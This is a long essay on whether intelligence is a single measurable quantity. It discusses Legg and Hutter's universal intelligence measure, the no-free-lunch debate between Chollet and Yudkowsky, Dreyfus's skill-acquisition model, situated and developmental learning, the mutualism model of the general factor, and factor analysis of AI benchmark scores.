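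Some of the machines in these proofs are plainly artificial, and a realist could object that nobody would choose them. But excluding them requires a way to say which machines are natural, and Leike and Hutter report no answer in sight. The choice of machine matters less for prediction. For an ideal predictor of a sequence, changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of mistakes, because the predictor sees each outcome and learns from it. But an agent that expects disaster if it leaves its routine may never leave it, and so never find out that it was wrong. The theory that supports prediction as a path to intelligence is therefore sounder than the theory that ranks agents.

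Even with an ordinary machine, the weights produce surprising rankings. Legg and Hutter describe a very basic learner that keeps a table of what it saw, what it did and what reward followed. It takes the action that looks best 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. They rank it above Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov, because Deep Blue is useless at everything except chess, which has very little weight. They think this is right for a measure of general intelligence, since Deep Blue would need its engineers to adapt it if the rules of chess changed, while Kasparov would still be formidable. They concede that they don't know where humans would rank, and that people might not score much higher than some learning algorithms.

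Simple environments dominate the score. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments need more than 100 bits to describe, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on those that need 100 or fewer. The score also can't be calculated exactly, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment. Legg later worked on an approximation with Veness, and their paper, *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), says that turning the definition into a practical test is not straightforward.

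Legg and Hutter show that a single number for intelligence is possible, which some pluralists deny, but not that there is one right number. If one agent does at least as well as another in every environment, it ranks at least as high however the environments are weighted. But if each agent does better in some environments, their order depends on the weights, which the agents' abilities don't determine.

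### No free lunch

A more radical objection is that no agent can be better than another overall, because their successes and failures cancel out. François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, used it in his 2017 essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*, alongside arguments about environment and culture. He wrote that general intelligence does not exist, citing the "no free lunch" theorem that no problem-solving algorithm can beat random chance across all possible problems.

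A small case shows why the theorem is true. Three coin flips have eight possible sequences. Two of them begin with two heads, and of those, one ends in heads and the other in tails. A rule that predicts "the same again" after two heads is therefore right once and wrong once, and so is a rule that predicts the opposite. The same is true for the other possible beginnings. If all sequences are equally likely, every rule is right half the time, however clever it is. Longer sequences and harder problems don't change this.

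Eliezer Yudkowsky answered in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. He accepts the theorem but says that the real world isn't a random draw from all possible worlds. In our world, a thousand heads in a row are strong evidence about the next flip, but they would be no evidence at all in a world where every sequence was equally likely.

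His main example is Laplace's rule of succession. Suppose a coin has some fixed chance of landing heads, and you begin by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After M heads and N tails, the probability that the next flip is heads is

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, this gives heads a chance of 151/227, or about two thirds. Before any flips, it gives one half. After four heads and no tails, it gives tails a chance of 1/6 rather than zero.

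A rule that always gives heads a 73% chance is ideal for a coin that lands heads 73% of the time, but it never adjusts to the results of the flips, whereas Laplace's rule adjusts to any coin. Yudkowsky adds that people can also spot patterns such as a repeating heads, tails, tails, where Laplace's rule would settle on a one-third chance of heads. The table gives each method's average loss in the long run, calculated as for language models (lower is better).

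| Source of the flips | Always 50% heads | Always 73% heads | Laplace's rule | Laplace's rule plus pattern-spotting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin with 73% heads | 0.693 | 0.583 | 0.583 | 0.583 |
| Coin with 7% heads | 0.693 | 1.240 | 0.254 | 0.254 |
| Fair coin | 0.693 | 0.812 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Heads, tails, tails, repeating | 0.693 | 0.978 | 0.637 | about 0 |

From the second column of losses to the last, each method does at least as well as the one before it in every row, and better in at least one. Yudkowsky calls this an informal ordering from less general rules to more general ones. He ranks people above Laplace's rule, and an ideal predictor that considers every computable pattern above people. This seems to me a good answer to Chollet's use of the theorem. Some learners are more general than others if we consider only the kinds of pattern our world tends to produce.

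But ranking the three methods doesn't give a unit for measuring the gaps between them, because the size of each improvement depends on the mix of problems. If the four kinds of source are equally common, moving from the fixed 73% rule to Laplace's rule lowers the average loss by 0.36, and moving from Laplace's rule to pattern-spotting lowers it by another 0.16. If nine in ten sources are repeating patterns and the other three kinds share the rest equally, the first step lowers it by 0.34 and the second by 0.57. The ranking is the same in both cases, but the larger improvement is the first step in one and the second step in the other. Someone who wants to say that intelligence rose twice as much this year as last year needs to know the mix of problems.

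Like Yudkowsky, Legg and Hutter avoid the theorem's conclusion by denying that all environments should count equally. This is legitimate, but it brings back the problem of how to set the weights. Legg and Hutter's score requires an exact weight for every environment, while Yudkowsky's milder claim requires only rough agreement about which patterns are common, because his examples are so far apart.

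Another version of the no-free-lunch argument doesn't rely on random worlds. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, point out that any system has limited energy, memory and time, so the more tasks it covers, the less it can devote to each. They doubt that a system built to fold both proteins and laundry would fold proteins as well as a specialist. They also think people only seem general because we can't see our own blind spots. Even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest human chess player, is bad at chess compared with computers.

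Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected in December 2025 that this view confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argued that a brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people never have enough of these, so in practice they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both sides may be right, since the first claim is about what a brain could do without limits and the second is about what people can do in practice.

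It is hard to settle from theory how much a generalist loses under a fixed budget. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that learning several tasks together helps when the tasks share structure and hurts when they compete for the same capacity. They propose judging AI by how quickly it learns useful new tasks rather than by a list of skills. But one system may learn languages faster while another learns surgery faster, and to rank them we have to decide how much each task matters. The paper leaves the definition of usefulness open, so its proposal also lacks a way to set these weights.

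### Chimpanzees and very large machines

People who worry about superintelligence often say that none of this matters much. *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?* argues that humans far outstrip chimpanzees even though animal intelligence isn't a single quantity. Yudkowsky makes a similar point in MIRI's reply to Chollet, who had written that an octopus is specialised in being an octopus and a human in being human. Yudkowsky responds that the human problem is much broader, which is why people have walked on the Moon and octopuses haven't. The Moon is very unlike the places where we evolved, but the physics we learned on Earth still works there. To anyone who doesn't want to call this an intelligence gap, he says "call it what you like".

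*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017), dated 1 April, parodies the inference from "this has many dimensions" to "nothing can greatly exceed us". It pretends to prove that no machine can ever be larger than a human. One of its seven arguments is that "human-level largeness" has no meaning, because it could refer to height, weight, volume or perhaps the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height. According to this argument, there are infinitely many such measures, so any future machine will surely be larger than people on some and smaller on others. The conclusion is ridiculous, because an aircraft carrier is larger than a person on any measure anyone would use.

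The joke works because all sensible measures of size agree about aircraft carriers, but such measures can also disagree. A giraffe is taller than a hippopotamus but usually lighter, so which is larger depends on whether we choose height or weight. The parody therefore refutes the claim that pluralism rules out superhuman machines, but it leaves open whether sensible measures of intelligence would agree about a given AI system.

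In 2025, AI's abilities were fairly clearly uneven compared with a human's. *Let's stop making “Intelligence scale” graphs with humans and AI* describes how Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro could program and write in dozens of languages, yet produced 401 words when asked for exactly 269. No human has such a mixture of skills, so the post concludes that people and AI don't belong on the same one-dimensional scale. But one reader reported that OpenAI's o3 got the word count right on the same task. Another expected AI to go from worse than humans at almost everything to better at almost everything in under five years, in which case a single line would be good enough for a rough graph. Such examples go out of date quickly, which is a reason not to rely much on any one of them, but a weaker reason to expect the unevenness itself to disappear, since new models may have new gaps.

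AGI Friday's *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* defends treating intelligence as one-dimensional as a simplification. It defines artificial general intelligence as the point at which we can no longer find ways in which AI is less capable than people. That point may be hard to locate, but a growing child still becomes smarter than a chimpanzee even though it is hard to identify the day it happens. The post concedes that an adult human isn't better than a chimpanzee at everything. A chimpanzee may well be better at judging which branches will hold its weight. The post argues that such exceptions matter less than people's ability to irrigate deserts and eradicate diseases, and the fact that chimpanzees survive because people let them.

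Pluralists can grant nearly all of this and still reject the quantity view. One system dominates another on a list of tasks if it is at least as good at each of them and better at one or more. Dominance orders the two systems but doesn't measure how far apart they are. Humans dominate both chimpanzees and mice on the tasks involved in reaching the Moon, but we can't infer from this that one gap is three times the other. Dominance is also possible only if the list leaves some tasks out. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent dominates any other across all computable environments, because for any two agents that ever act differently, some environment rewards the choice of one and punishes the choice of the other. We therefore have to choose the list, and for most purposes it should contain things that people care about.

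Whether an AI system is "better at almost everything" depends on how the tasks are counted. Suppose a system beats people at programming but not at nursing. If a list splits programming into 100 tasks and counts nursing as one, the system is better at 99% of tasks, but if the list does the reverse, it is better at about 1%. Weighting the tasks by wages or hours worked would be sensible for an economic forecast, but the result would measure economic usefulness and would change with the labour market.

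The remaining weaknesses may also matter even if they are few. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, who helped with AGI Friday's argument and came to agree with much of it, still expects even very skilled AI systems to do some things that look incredibly stupid and harm the systems themselves. They may learn to avoid what they do badly, as people turn on the light before entering a dark room, but a system that attempts something really big will probably run into some of its weak points. He thinks AI could still be dangerous, but that a catastrophe would look stranger than the usual picture of a machine that solves every problem smoothly. If he is right, anyone assessing whether a system could carry out such a plan has to look at its worst skills, which a high average score could hide.

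## The case that skill comes from situation and development

*On rereading* (Duguid, 2013), an essay about the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, presents two natural explanations for why a machine fails at something people find easy. The machine may lack computing power, in which case we can wait for faster chips to fix the problem. Or the idea that human intelligence is a kind of computation may be flawed, at least as cognitive scientists of the time understood it.

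People who hold the situated and developmental view usually prefer the second explanation. Pluralists replace one amount of intelligence with several, whereas situated theorists doubt that skill is an amount of anything inside the agent, because it depends partly on the person's surroundings, tools and colleagues. A nurse who moves to a new hospital will be worse at her job for a while, even though she keeps her training, because she doesn't know where things are or whom to ask. Developmental theorists add that how someone acquired a skill helps determine what the skill is. These two ideas support each other, but one can hold either alone.

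### How a driver stops following rules

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus spent decades criticising AI researchers who tried to write human knowledge down as rules. He and his brother Stuart, an applied mathematician, also studied how adults learn from an instructor. *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1980), a report for the US Air Force, drew on pilots, chess players and language learners. *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition* (Stuart Dreyfus, 2004) gives a revised version of the model, which is easiest to follow through his example of a driver.

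A novice learns to shift into second gear when the speedometer reads ten. If she follows this rule on a hill or with a heavy load, the car stalls. An advanced beginner also listens to the engine, having learned from examples what a straining engine sounds like. A competent driver notices so many things that she has to choose which ones matter. Leaving a motorway on a tight curve, she considers her speed and the road surface, decides she is going too fast, and works out what to do. On the same curve, a proficient driver feels at once that she is going too fast but still has to decide whether to brake. An expert lifts her foot off the accelerator and brakes by the right amount without having to decide.

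Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus argue that rules alone can't make a learner an expert, because she will meet more situations than anyone could name and write instructions for. Experience teaches her to tell apart situations that used to look alike, and to respond differently to each. They cite estimates that strong chess players can distinguish 50,000 to 100,000 types of position. If expertise consists of this ability, giving a computer more speed and more rules would help it do what a novice does faster, but would not make it an expert.

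Their most striking case is Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, who played a slightly weaker master at five seconds a move while adding up numbers he heard about once a second. He more than held his own over a series of games. This is good evidence that a strong player can choose moves with little or no conscious calculation, but weaker evidence about what his brain was doing instead. Stuart Dreyfus doesn't report how Kaplan did against the same opponent without the adding.

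A rival explanation comes from an older theory, which Conway-Smith (2026) builds on in *Metacognitive Skill Learning*, that practice turns explicit strategies into automatic routines. Kaplan could still be following rules, but so quickly and easily that they leave his attention free for arithmetic. The brothers conceded in 1980 that no argument of principle rules this out, but insisted that there wasn't "a shred of experimental evidence" for it. Both explanations predict that Kaplan can add while he plays, so his games can't show which is right.

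The 1980 report also cites a reasoning experiment that bears more directly on the carry-over claim. Psychologists showed people four cards marked A, D, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They asked which cards must be turned over to check the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number breaks the rule. Most people choose A and 4, or only A. In a later version, people imagined they were postal workers checking that every sealed letter had a fivepenny stamp. The correct choice was to turn over the sealed envelope and the one with a fourpenny stamp, which is logically the same problem. Of 24 people, 22 solved the envelope version, but only 7 solved the version with arbitrary symbols.

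If people had an amount of reasoning ability that they carried from task to task, we wouldn't expect a change of wording to matter this much. A tester would have concluded that most of these people couldn't reason about such rules after using only the cards, but that nearly all of them could after using only the envelopes. Experts also depend on familiar situations. In *Revisiting the Six Stages of Skill Acquisition* (2021), Rousse and Stuart Dreyfus repeat the Dreyfus brothers' slogan that experts do what normally works, provided that things are proceeding normally. An expert facing something unfamiliar goes back to calculating, much as a beginner does.

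### Networks without bodies

The brothers' original criticism doesn't fit language models very well, because these models learn from examples instead of written rules. Hubert Dreyfus saw this kind of learning as support for his own account. In *Intelligence without representation* (2002), he describes neural networks as a model of how past experience can shape a response without the brain looking up a stored memory.

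Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, trained a network on 10 million chess games in which an ordinary chess engine had rated the available moves. The network then reached grandmaster level in fast online games against people without looking ahead. It plays somewhat as Kaplan did, except that its developers supplied the experience by running computers. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) compares language models with Cook Ding, a butcher in an old Chinese story. No list of rules could cover every combination of wrist angle, force and bone, and the paper argues that rules fail to capture a language model's abilities for the same reason. One can therefore accept the Dreyfus account of expertise and conclude that machines can have that expertise.

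Dreyfus also doubted that a network would generalise as people do, because any two things are alike in countless ways. A tree stump is like a chair because you can sit on it, like a table because it has a flat top, and like a barrel because of its shape. A network that has seen many examples of seats may have learned to pick out wooden things with flat tops, and its designer will find out only when it classifies a table as a seat. Dreyfus thinks people avoid such mistakes because they share a brain structure, their bodies make them meet some things early and often (such as whatever is within reach), and similar things satisfy them. A network with no front or back and no feelings about failure has none of this help, so he thought the odds were overwhelmingly against its learning to classify situations as we do. Dreyfus and Dreyfus had already suggested in 1988, in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling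 the Brain*, that a network might need humanlike needs, emotions and vulnerability to injury.

The strong form of this prediction looks wrong. Language models have no bodies, but they can usually tell you which objects a tired walker could sit on. This is probably because people with bodies wrote the text they learned from, so many of the similarities that matter to us show up in how we use words. A weaker form still holds, because people don't put everything into words, and few of us could describe, for example, how firmly to hold an egg.

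*What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) lists embodiment as a requirement for general intelligence, though a more contested one than causal reasoning. It also cites models such as OpenVLA and pi-0, which learn from recordings that pair a real robot's camera images and instructions with its movements. These models get at least some of the experience that text leaves out. A developer can pay for more recordings, but a physical robot has to perform the movements for each one in real time.

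*The Metaphysics We Train* (2026) argues that none of this answers the deeper criticism. A language model multiplies lists of numbers to determine which words are relevant to each other. According to the paper, this only calculates relevance, whereas a person cares about it. That may be true, but it matters to a forecast only if caring changes what a system can do. Stuart Dreyfus thinks it does for people. He cites Patricia Benner's research on student nurses, which found that trainees who avoided emotional involvement stopped improving and eventually burned out. This suggests that human learners need to care, but the chess network became very good without, as far as anyone can tell, caring about anything.

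### A photocopier and a canoe

Suchman (1985), in *Plans and Situated Actions*, criticises a different part of the older picture, the idea that people act by making a plan and carrying it out. At Xerox's research centre in California, she watched people trying to use a photocopier with a computerised help system. She argues that people use plans as resources when they act, but that plans don't determine what they do. For example, a canoeist may plan a route through rapids to get into a good position to use her skills, but once she is in the water she responds to the current.

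Women of IxD's *Challenging the Assumptions of Technology as an Automator* retells one case from this work. After a paper jam, a copier displays an instruction to reload all the pages in their original order, but the user can see that only the last page still needs copying. The instruction fits the designers' plan but not the situation, because the designers had to decide in advance what each event would mean. Suchman thinks no designer can do this completely, because the context of an action is always open-ended.

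More computing power would only have helped that copier reach the same wrong conclusion faster, because it could detect only a few of the user's actions, such as pressing a button. A camera or the ability to hold a conversation might have helped. *Plans and Situated Actions* describes successful interaction as something people achieve together, partly by noticing and repairing misunderstandings. Current language models can do some of that. If a user explains that only the last page is missing, a model can replace its first instruction with a better one. Suchman's criticism therefore applies most strongly to systems whose designers fix the meaning of every event beforehand. But the help that newer systems give still depends on how much information they receive about the situation. A capable model that receives only a typed sentence may have less information about the jam than the person standing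 next to the copier.

### Learning by taking part

Jean Lave, an anthropologist, and Etienne Wenger extended the argument from action to learning. *Situated Learning* (1991) describes learning as a change in how someone takes part in a community's work. Newcomers begin with small but useful tasks and gradually take on more central ones, a process Lave and Wenger call legitimate peripheral participation.

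Apprentice tailors in Liberia learn to make clothes in roughly the reverse of the order in which tailors make them. An apprentice starts by sewing on buttons and hemming cuffs. This work is useful, and because he handles finished garments, he sees how a pair of trousers should turn out. Next he learns to sew the pieces together, which teaches him why they are shaped as they are. Cutting the cloth, where a mistake would waste expensive material, comes last. Apprentices get little formal teaching because they learn much of what a teacher would tell them by doing the tasks in this order.

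They contrast the tailors with trainee butchers in American supermarkets. Some managers put trainees on the meat-wrapping machine, where they couldn't watch the experienced butchers cut. These trainees learned little about cutting, and being cleverer wouldn't have let them see it done.

Both cases show that access to the work matters a great deal. They don't show that individual ability matters little, because Lave and Wenger didn't compare quick and slow apprentices in the same shop. An advocate of the quantity view could say that intelligence is how much someone gets out of a given amount of access. The situated theorist can reply that access is unequal, and that a person's standing in the shop decides who will show them what. A forecaster would have to ask how much access AI systems will get, because a company that won't let an AI system see its files or make small mistakes limits it in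 the same way that a shop limits an apprentice kept at the wrapping machine.

### What babies do before they can reason

In *A Dynamic Systems Approach to the Development of Cognition and Action* (1994), the developmental psychologists Esther Thelen and Linda Smith argue that a child assembles an ability on the spot from brain, body and surroundings. They question whether abilities are stored in the mind, ready for use. A newborn held upright with its feet on a table makes stepping movements, which stop after about two months and return towards the end of the first year. Scientists used to explain the disappearance as the maturing brain suppressing a reflex.

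Thelen and her colleagues noticed that babies who had stopped stepping still made much the same movements when they kicked while lying on their backs. When the experimenters held these babies upright in warm water, they stepped again. When the experimenters put small weights on the legs of babies who were still stepping, those babies stepped less. The babies' legs had gained weight faster than strength. A test of whether a three-month-old can step would therefore give different results on a table and in water.

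Thelen and Smith's experiments on movement are more convincing than the extension to thought in general, because algebra seems less likely than movement to depend on the weight of one's legs. But the experiments show how easily a tester can mistake a fact about the setting for a fact about the mind.

In *The Development of Embodied Cognition* (2005), Smith and the computer scientist Michael Gasser advise AI designers to give a system several senses, let it learn in stages, give it a body, put it among people, let it explore, and teach it a language. In one of their examples, a ribbon connects a baby's ankle to a mobile overhead. When the baby kicks, the mobile moves, and the baby soon kicks more. Nobody set the baby this task or collected training data for it. The baby learned by moving that it could affect the world, and each kick let it see, hear and feel the result at the same time.

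Language models start with language, which these babies learn last. That order worked much better than one would have expected from the six lessons. Developers have since applied several of the lessons, in a different order, by adding images, sound, feedback from people and practice at tasks. It is still unclear whether the order matters in the end.

In *Childhood as a Solution to Explore–Exploit Tensions* (2020), Alison Gopnik, another developmental psychologist, explains why childhood is so long. Any learner has to choose between using what she already knows and exploring for something better. Someone who has just moved to a city, for example, can return to the first decent restaurant she finds or try a new one. Returning gives her a better dinner tonight on average, but if she always returns, she will never find a better one. Exploring is most useful when there is plenty of time left to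 use what one learns. Gopnik thinks evolution solved the problem by giving us a long, protected childhood in which we explore while parents and other carers do the work of looking after us, followed by an adulthood in which we use what we found.

In *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults in an approach-avoid task*, Liquin and Gopnik (2022) had children and adults play a game in which avoiding losses could stop players from discovering the real rule. Young children explored more than adults and learned the rule better, although they expected exploring to lead to losses. Adults were better at playing safe. The result gives no single ranking of intelligence, because ranking players by points will favour adults and ranking them by knowledge of the rule will favour children.

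### Libraries, markets and minds

Gopnik compares large language models to writing, printing, markets and bureaucracies rather than to children. In *Large AI Models Are Cultural and Social Technologies* (*Science*, 2025), she argues with the political scientist Henry Farrell, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans that we should think of the models mainly as another technology that lets people use what other people know, rather than as intelligent agents. A market price, for example, summarises what many buyers and sellers know about a product, although none of them knows all of it. A language model similarly summarises a huge amount of what people have written and makes it available on request.

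If this is right, asking how intelligent a model is may be like asking how intelligent a library is. A bigger library is more useful, but it isn't more intelligent than its readers. The claim that compute and money increase capability could still be true in a modest form, since spending more would improve the summary. But we would expect AI to affect society more as printing did than as a new species would, and the effects would depend on the institutions that use it.

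The comparison works less well for AI agents. An agent can find a fault in a program, try a repair, notice that it failed and try another. A library can't do this, and it has no time horizon for METR to measure, as an agent does. Defenders of the comparison can point out that bureaucracies also act, and carry out projects that last for years. That seems right, but we compare organisations by what they can get done, and some are much more capable than others. So calling a system a social technology doesn't by itself prevent us from asking how capable it is.

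### Correlated abilities without a common cause

Human test scores provide some of the most natural support for the quantity view. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, notes that a single general factor typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation in people's scores. He distinguishes this statistical fact from the claim that a single mental capacity causes it.

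Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, show how the pattern could arise without any such capacity. In their mutualism model, separate abilities help each other grow. A child with a larger vocabulary understands more of what she reads about numbers, for example, and a child who reasons well can guess the meanings of more new words. Each ability grows according to

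dx<sub>i</sub>/dt = a<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub>(1 − x<sub>i</sub>/K<sub>i</sub>) + (a<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub>/K<sub>i</sub>) Σ<sub>j≠i</sub> M<sub>ij</sub>x<sub>j</sub>

x<sub>i</sub> is the level of ability i, a<sub>i</sub> is how fast it grows, and K<sub>i</sub> is the limit it would reach alone. M<sub>ij</sub> is how much ability j helps ability i. The first part of the equation describes growth that slows as the ability nears its limit. The second part adds help from the other abilities.

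Growth stops when the right-hand side is zero. Dividing by a<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub>/K<sub>i</sub> and rearranging gives

x<sub>i</sub> = K<sub>i</sub> + Σ<sub>j≠i</sub> M<sub>ij</sub>x<sub>j</sub>

So each ability ends up at its own limit plus the help it gets. With two abilities that help each other by the same amount c, this becomes

x<sub>1</sub> = K<sub>1</sub> + cx<sub>2</sub> and x<sub>2</sub> = K<sub>2</sub> + cx<sub>1</sub>

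and solving the two equations together gives

x<sub>1</sub> = (K<sub>1</sub> + cK<sub>2</sub>)/(1 − c²) and x<sub>2</sub> = (K<sub>2</sub> + cK<sub>1</sub>)/(1 − c²)

Suppose that K<sub>1</sub> and K<sub>2</sub> vary independently from person to person, with the same variance. The final abilities are still correlated, because each contains a share of both limits. Apart from a common factor that cancels, their covariance is 2c and the variance of each is 1 + c², so the correlation is 2c/(1 + c²). If c is 0.3, this is 0.6/1.09, or about 0.55. The tests would therefore show a sizeable general factor even though nothing in the model corresponds to general intelligence.

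Weak help can have a large effect when there are many abilities. With ten abilities and c = 0.05 between every pair, the same calculation gives correlations of about 0.21. Doubling c to 0.10 raises them to about 0.92. When c reaches one ninth, the help outweighs the limits and the abilities never settle at stable levels. The model can therefore produce almost any positive correlation, so a good fit to test scores isn't much evidence for it.

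*Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development* (Kievit, Lindenberger and colleagues, 2017) reports on 785 people aged 14 to 25 who were tested twice. Those who began with better vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and those who began with better reasoning gained more in vocabulary. The mutualism model, in which abilities strengthen each other as they develop, fitted these changes better than the alternatives the researchers tried. A common cause could also contribute.

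Investment can still raise ability under mutualism. Suppose both limits are 10 and c is 0.3. Both abilities then settle at about 14.3. If better teaching raises the first limit to 12, the first ability rises by 2.2 and the second by about 0.7, even though teaching in the second hasn't changed. Money spent on one skill therefore improves others, but unevenly, and a forecaster would need to know how much each skill helps each of the others. To apply the model to AI, one would also have to show that learning one ability speeds up another during training. Developers could test this by adding, for example, programming practice and measuring how much a model improves in other fields.

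### Chollet on brains and civilisation

In *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*, Chollet uses the no-free-lunch theorem and also argues that a person's intelligence depends on much more than a brain. He gives the example of a gifted child born 10,000 years ago, who would have grown up with a language of perhaps 5,000 words, no writing, and few intellectual challenges. He also cites children who grew up without human company and, he says, could no longer learn language when they returned. He compares improving only the brain to speeding up a factory's conveyor belt, which doesn't increase output if the rest of the factory stays the same.

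Chollet thinks our surroundings limit what we can achieve more than our brains do, even today. If brains were the main limit, he argues, people with exceptionally high IQs would have exceptional power, and most don't. Scientists make discoveries with computers, notation, colleagues and centuries of earlier work, so he locates most human intelligence in civilisation. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) makes a similar distinction between intelligence, an individual's cognitive capacity, and "techne", a more general ability to solve problems using aids such as tools. On Chollet's view, an AI with a superhuman brain would be one more contributor to civilisation's progress and couldn't outpace it.

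In MIRI's reply, Yudkowsky answers with the example of Go. People store their knowledge of the game in records of old matches and in the heads of experienced players, and nobody could become a champion by working it all out alone. DeepMind's first AlphaGo also learned from human games, but its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules and played against itself. After three days, it was far better than any human, without the knowledge of Go that civilisation had accumulated over centuries. Yudkowsky adds that humanity had no outside teacher either, and he sees no strong reason why an AI couldn't teach itself scientific reasoning.

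On deprived children, he argues that Chollet infers too much. Human vision also fails to develop properly without light in childhood, but this doesn't mean that the light contains the design of the visual system. Babies have always had light, so evolution could produce genes that relied on it. Babies have also always had other people around them. Their dependence on company therefore shows that the human mind uses it, and leaves open how much of the mind's structure comes from it. It shows even less about machines, because engineers aren't limited to designs that evolution could reach. (Evolution never produced steel bones, but we have skyscrapers.)

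Yudkowsky also objects to a step from "some experience is necessary" to "a lot of experience is necessary". He is right that the second claim doesn't follow from the first, but AlphaGo Zero did need a lot of experience. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reports that the program played 4.9 million games in those three days. A person who took an hour over each game and never slept would need about 560 years. The program did not draw on civilisation's long history, but it needed a great deal of experience of its own, which DeepMind's computers let it gain quickly.

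Go was also unusually well suited to computers, because a program can simulate the game perfectly and determine with certainty who has won. Yudkowsky asks why one should suppose there is a sharp distinction between Go and general problem-solving. At least part of an answer is that a program can't simulate an untested drug's effect on the liver by applying a page of rules, as it can a game of Go.

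In *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Crivello grants that nearly all of what most people can do depends on the century in which they were born, but he thinks brains are the bottleneck at the frontier. Many physicists had better jobs and more colleagues than Einstein, who was working in a patent office when he discovered special relativity. This shows that good surroundings weren't enough, but Einstein couldn't have made the discovery in 1500 either. Ability and surroundings both mattered, and the bottleneck is whichever is in short supply at the time.

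Boaz Barak (2017), in *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, agrees with Chollet that intelligence alone rarely brings an individual great influence, but thinks science has been accelerating because scientists use its results to build better tools. Quantum physics helps engineers build computers, and computer simulations help physicists. So locating intelligence in civilisation doesn't imply that progress is slow. Yudkowsky expects some bottlenecks. He guesses that making AI researchers think 1,000 times faster might speed up their field by a factor of only 50, and that giving today's researchers computers 1,000 times faster would speed it up by a factor of at most 5, though either would still be an enormous change.

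### Buying a history of learning

The best reply for the quantity view accepts much of what the developmental theorists say. Skill may come from a history of learning, but training is also a history of learning, and developers can pay for it. They choose what a model reads, the order in which it practises, and which results count as success. Investors can pay for a machine's exploration much as parents and communities pay for a child's years of exploration.

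Every person has to start learning from the beginning, but if one AI system has served a long apprenticeship, its copies don't have to repeat it. The learner doesn't have to be efficient either. Crivello points out that AlphaGo used about a megawatt of power, as much as 50,000 human brains, and that energy efficiency doesn't affect who wins at Go.

This reply turns much of the situated view into a question about how much practice costs. Millions of games of Go are cheap to play, and practice at mathematics or programming is cheap when a computer can check the answers. Practice in a hospital is expensive because a better computer doesn't make patients recover faster, and because the hospital has to agree to let the learner in. Copying a trained system also helps less there, since what it learned on one ward may not apply on the next.

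More spending can shorten some of these histories by letting many of them run in parallel. A thousand robots can practise picking up eggs in a thousand rooms and pool what they learn. But finding out whether a new way of teaching seven-year-olds to read still helps them at fifteen takes eight years, no matter how many schools try it or how many chips the developer buys.

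## Whether AI test results reduce to one number

If AI models differ mainly in how much they have of one thing, a model that does well on one test should do well on the others. Nearly every study of benchmark scores has found roughly this pattern. It is much less clear why it occurs and how much a single number leaves out.

### Five invented models and three tests

Here are some invented percentage scores.

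| Model | Maths | Programming | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| B | 30 | 30 | 65 |
| C | 40 | 50 | 70 |
| D | 50 | 60 | 80 |
| E | 60 | 70 | 75 |

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Maths scores correlate at 0.9 with both programming and law scores, and programming scores correlate at 0.8 with law scores. All three correlations are positive, a pattern called a positive manifold.

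Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of scores that captures as much as possible of the differences between models. It usually begins by rescaling the scores so that every test has the same spread, since otherwise the test with the most widely spread scores would dominate. The scores on each test here are evenly spaced, so we can do this by counting steps from the average. Model A is two steps below average in maths, one in programming and two in law, for a total of −5. The totals for the other models are −4, 0, 4 and 5. The best weights are almost equal, so these totals are very nearly the first principal component.

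The first component accounts for 91% of the variance, the usual measure of how much scores differ. A second component, the programming score minus the law score, accounts for 7%, and a third for the remaining 2%. Someone who knew only the totals could reconstruct the table fairly well, but wouldn't know that E is worse than D at law.

These percentages are easy to misread, because they depend on the number of tests. If there are K tests and every pair correlates at r, the first component's share is

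(1 + (K − 1)r)/K

The first principal component of K tests explains at least 1/K of the variance in scores, even if the tests are unrelated. If it explains 50%, the average correlation between tests is about 0.38 with five tests and about 0.48 with thirty.

Factor analysis is a related method for capturing only what the tests have in common. It treats the rest as noise or as specific to one test. To decide how many components or factors to keep, researchers often use parallel analysis, which compares each one with those found in random data of the same dimensions. Neither principal component analysis nor factor analysis can identify a cause. The mutualism model illustrates this for people, since it shows how a large general factor can appear without any general ability causing it.

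### From three factors to one

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, but they concluded that the models' abilities were not a single thing. They found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling (predicting text) and reasoning. Together the factors accounted for 82% of the variance, and their correlations with each other ranged from 0.22 to 0.51. The sample was small for so many tasks, and the three-factor model fitted poorly, scoring 0.70 on an index where researchers usually want at least 0.95.

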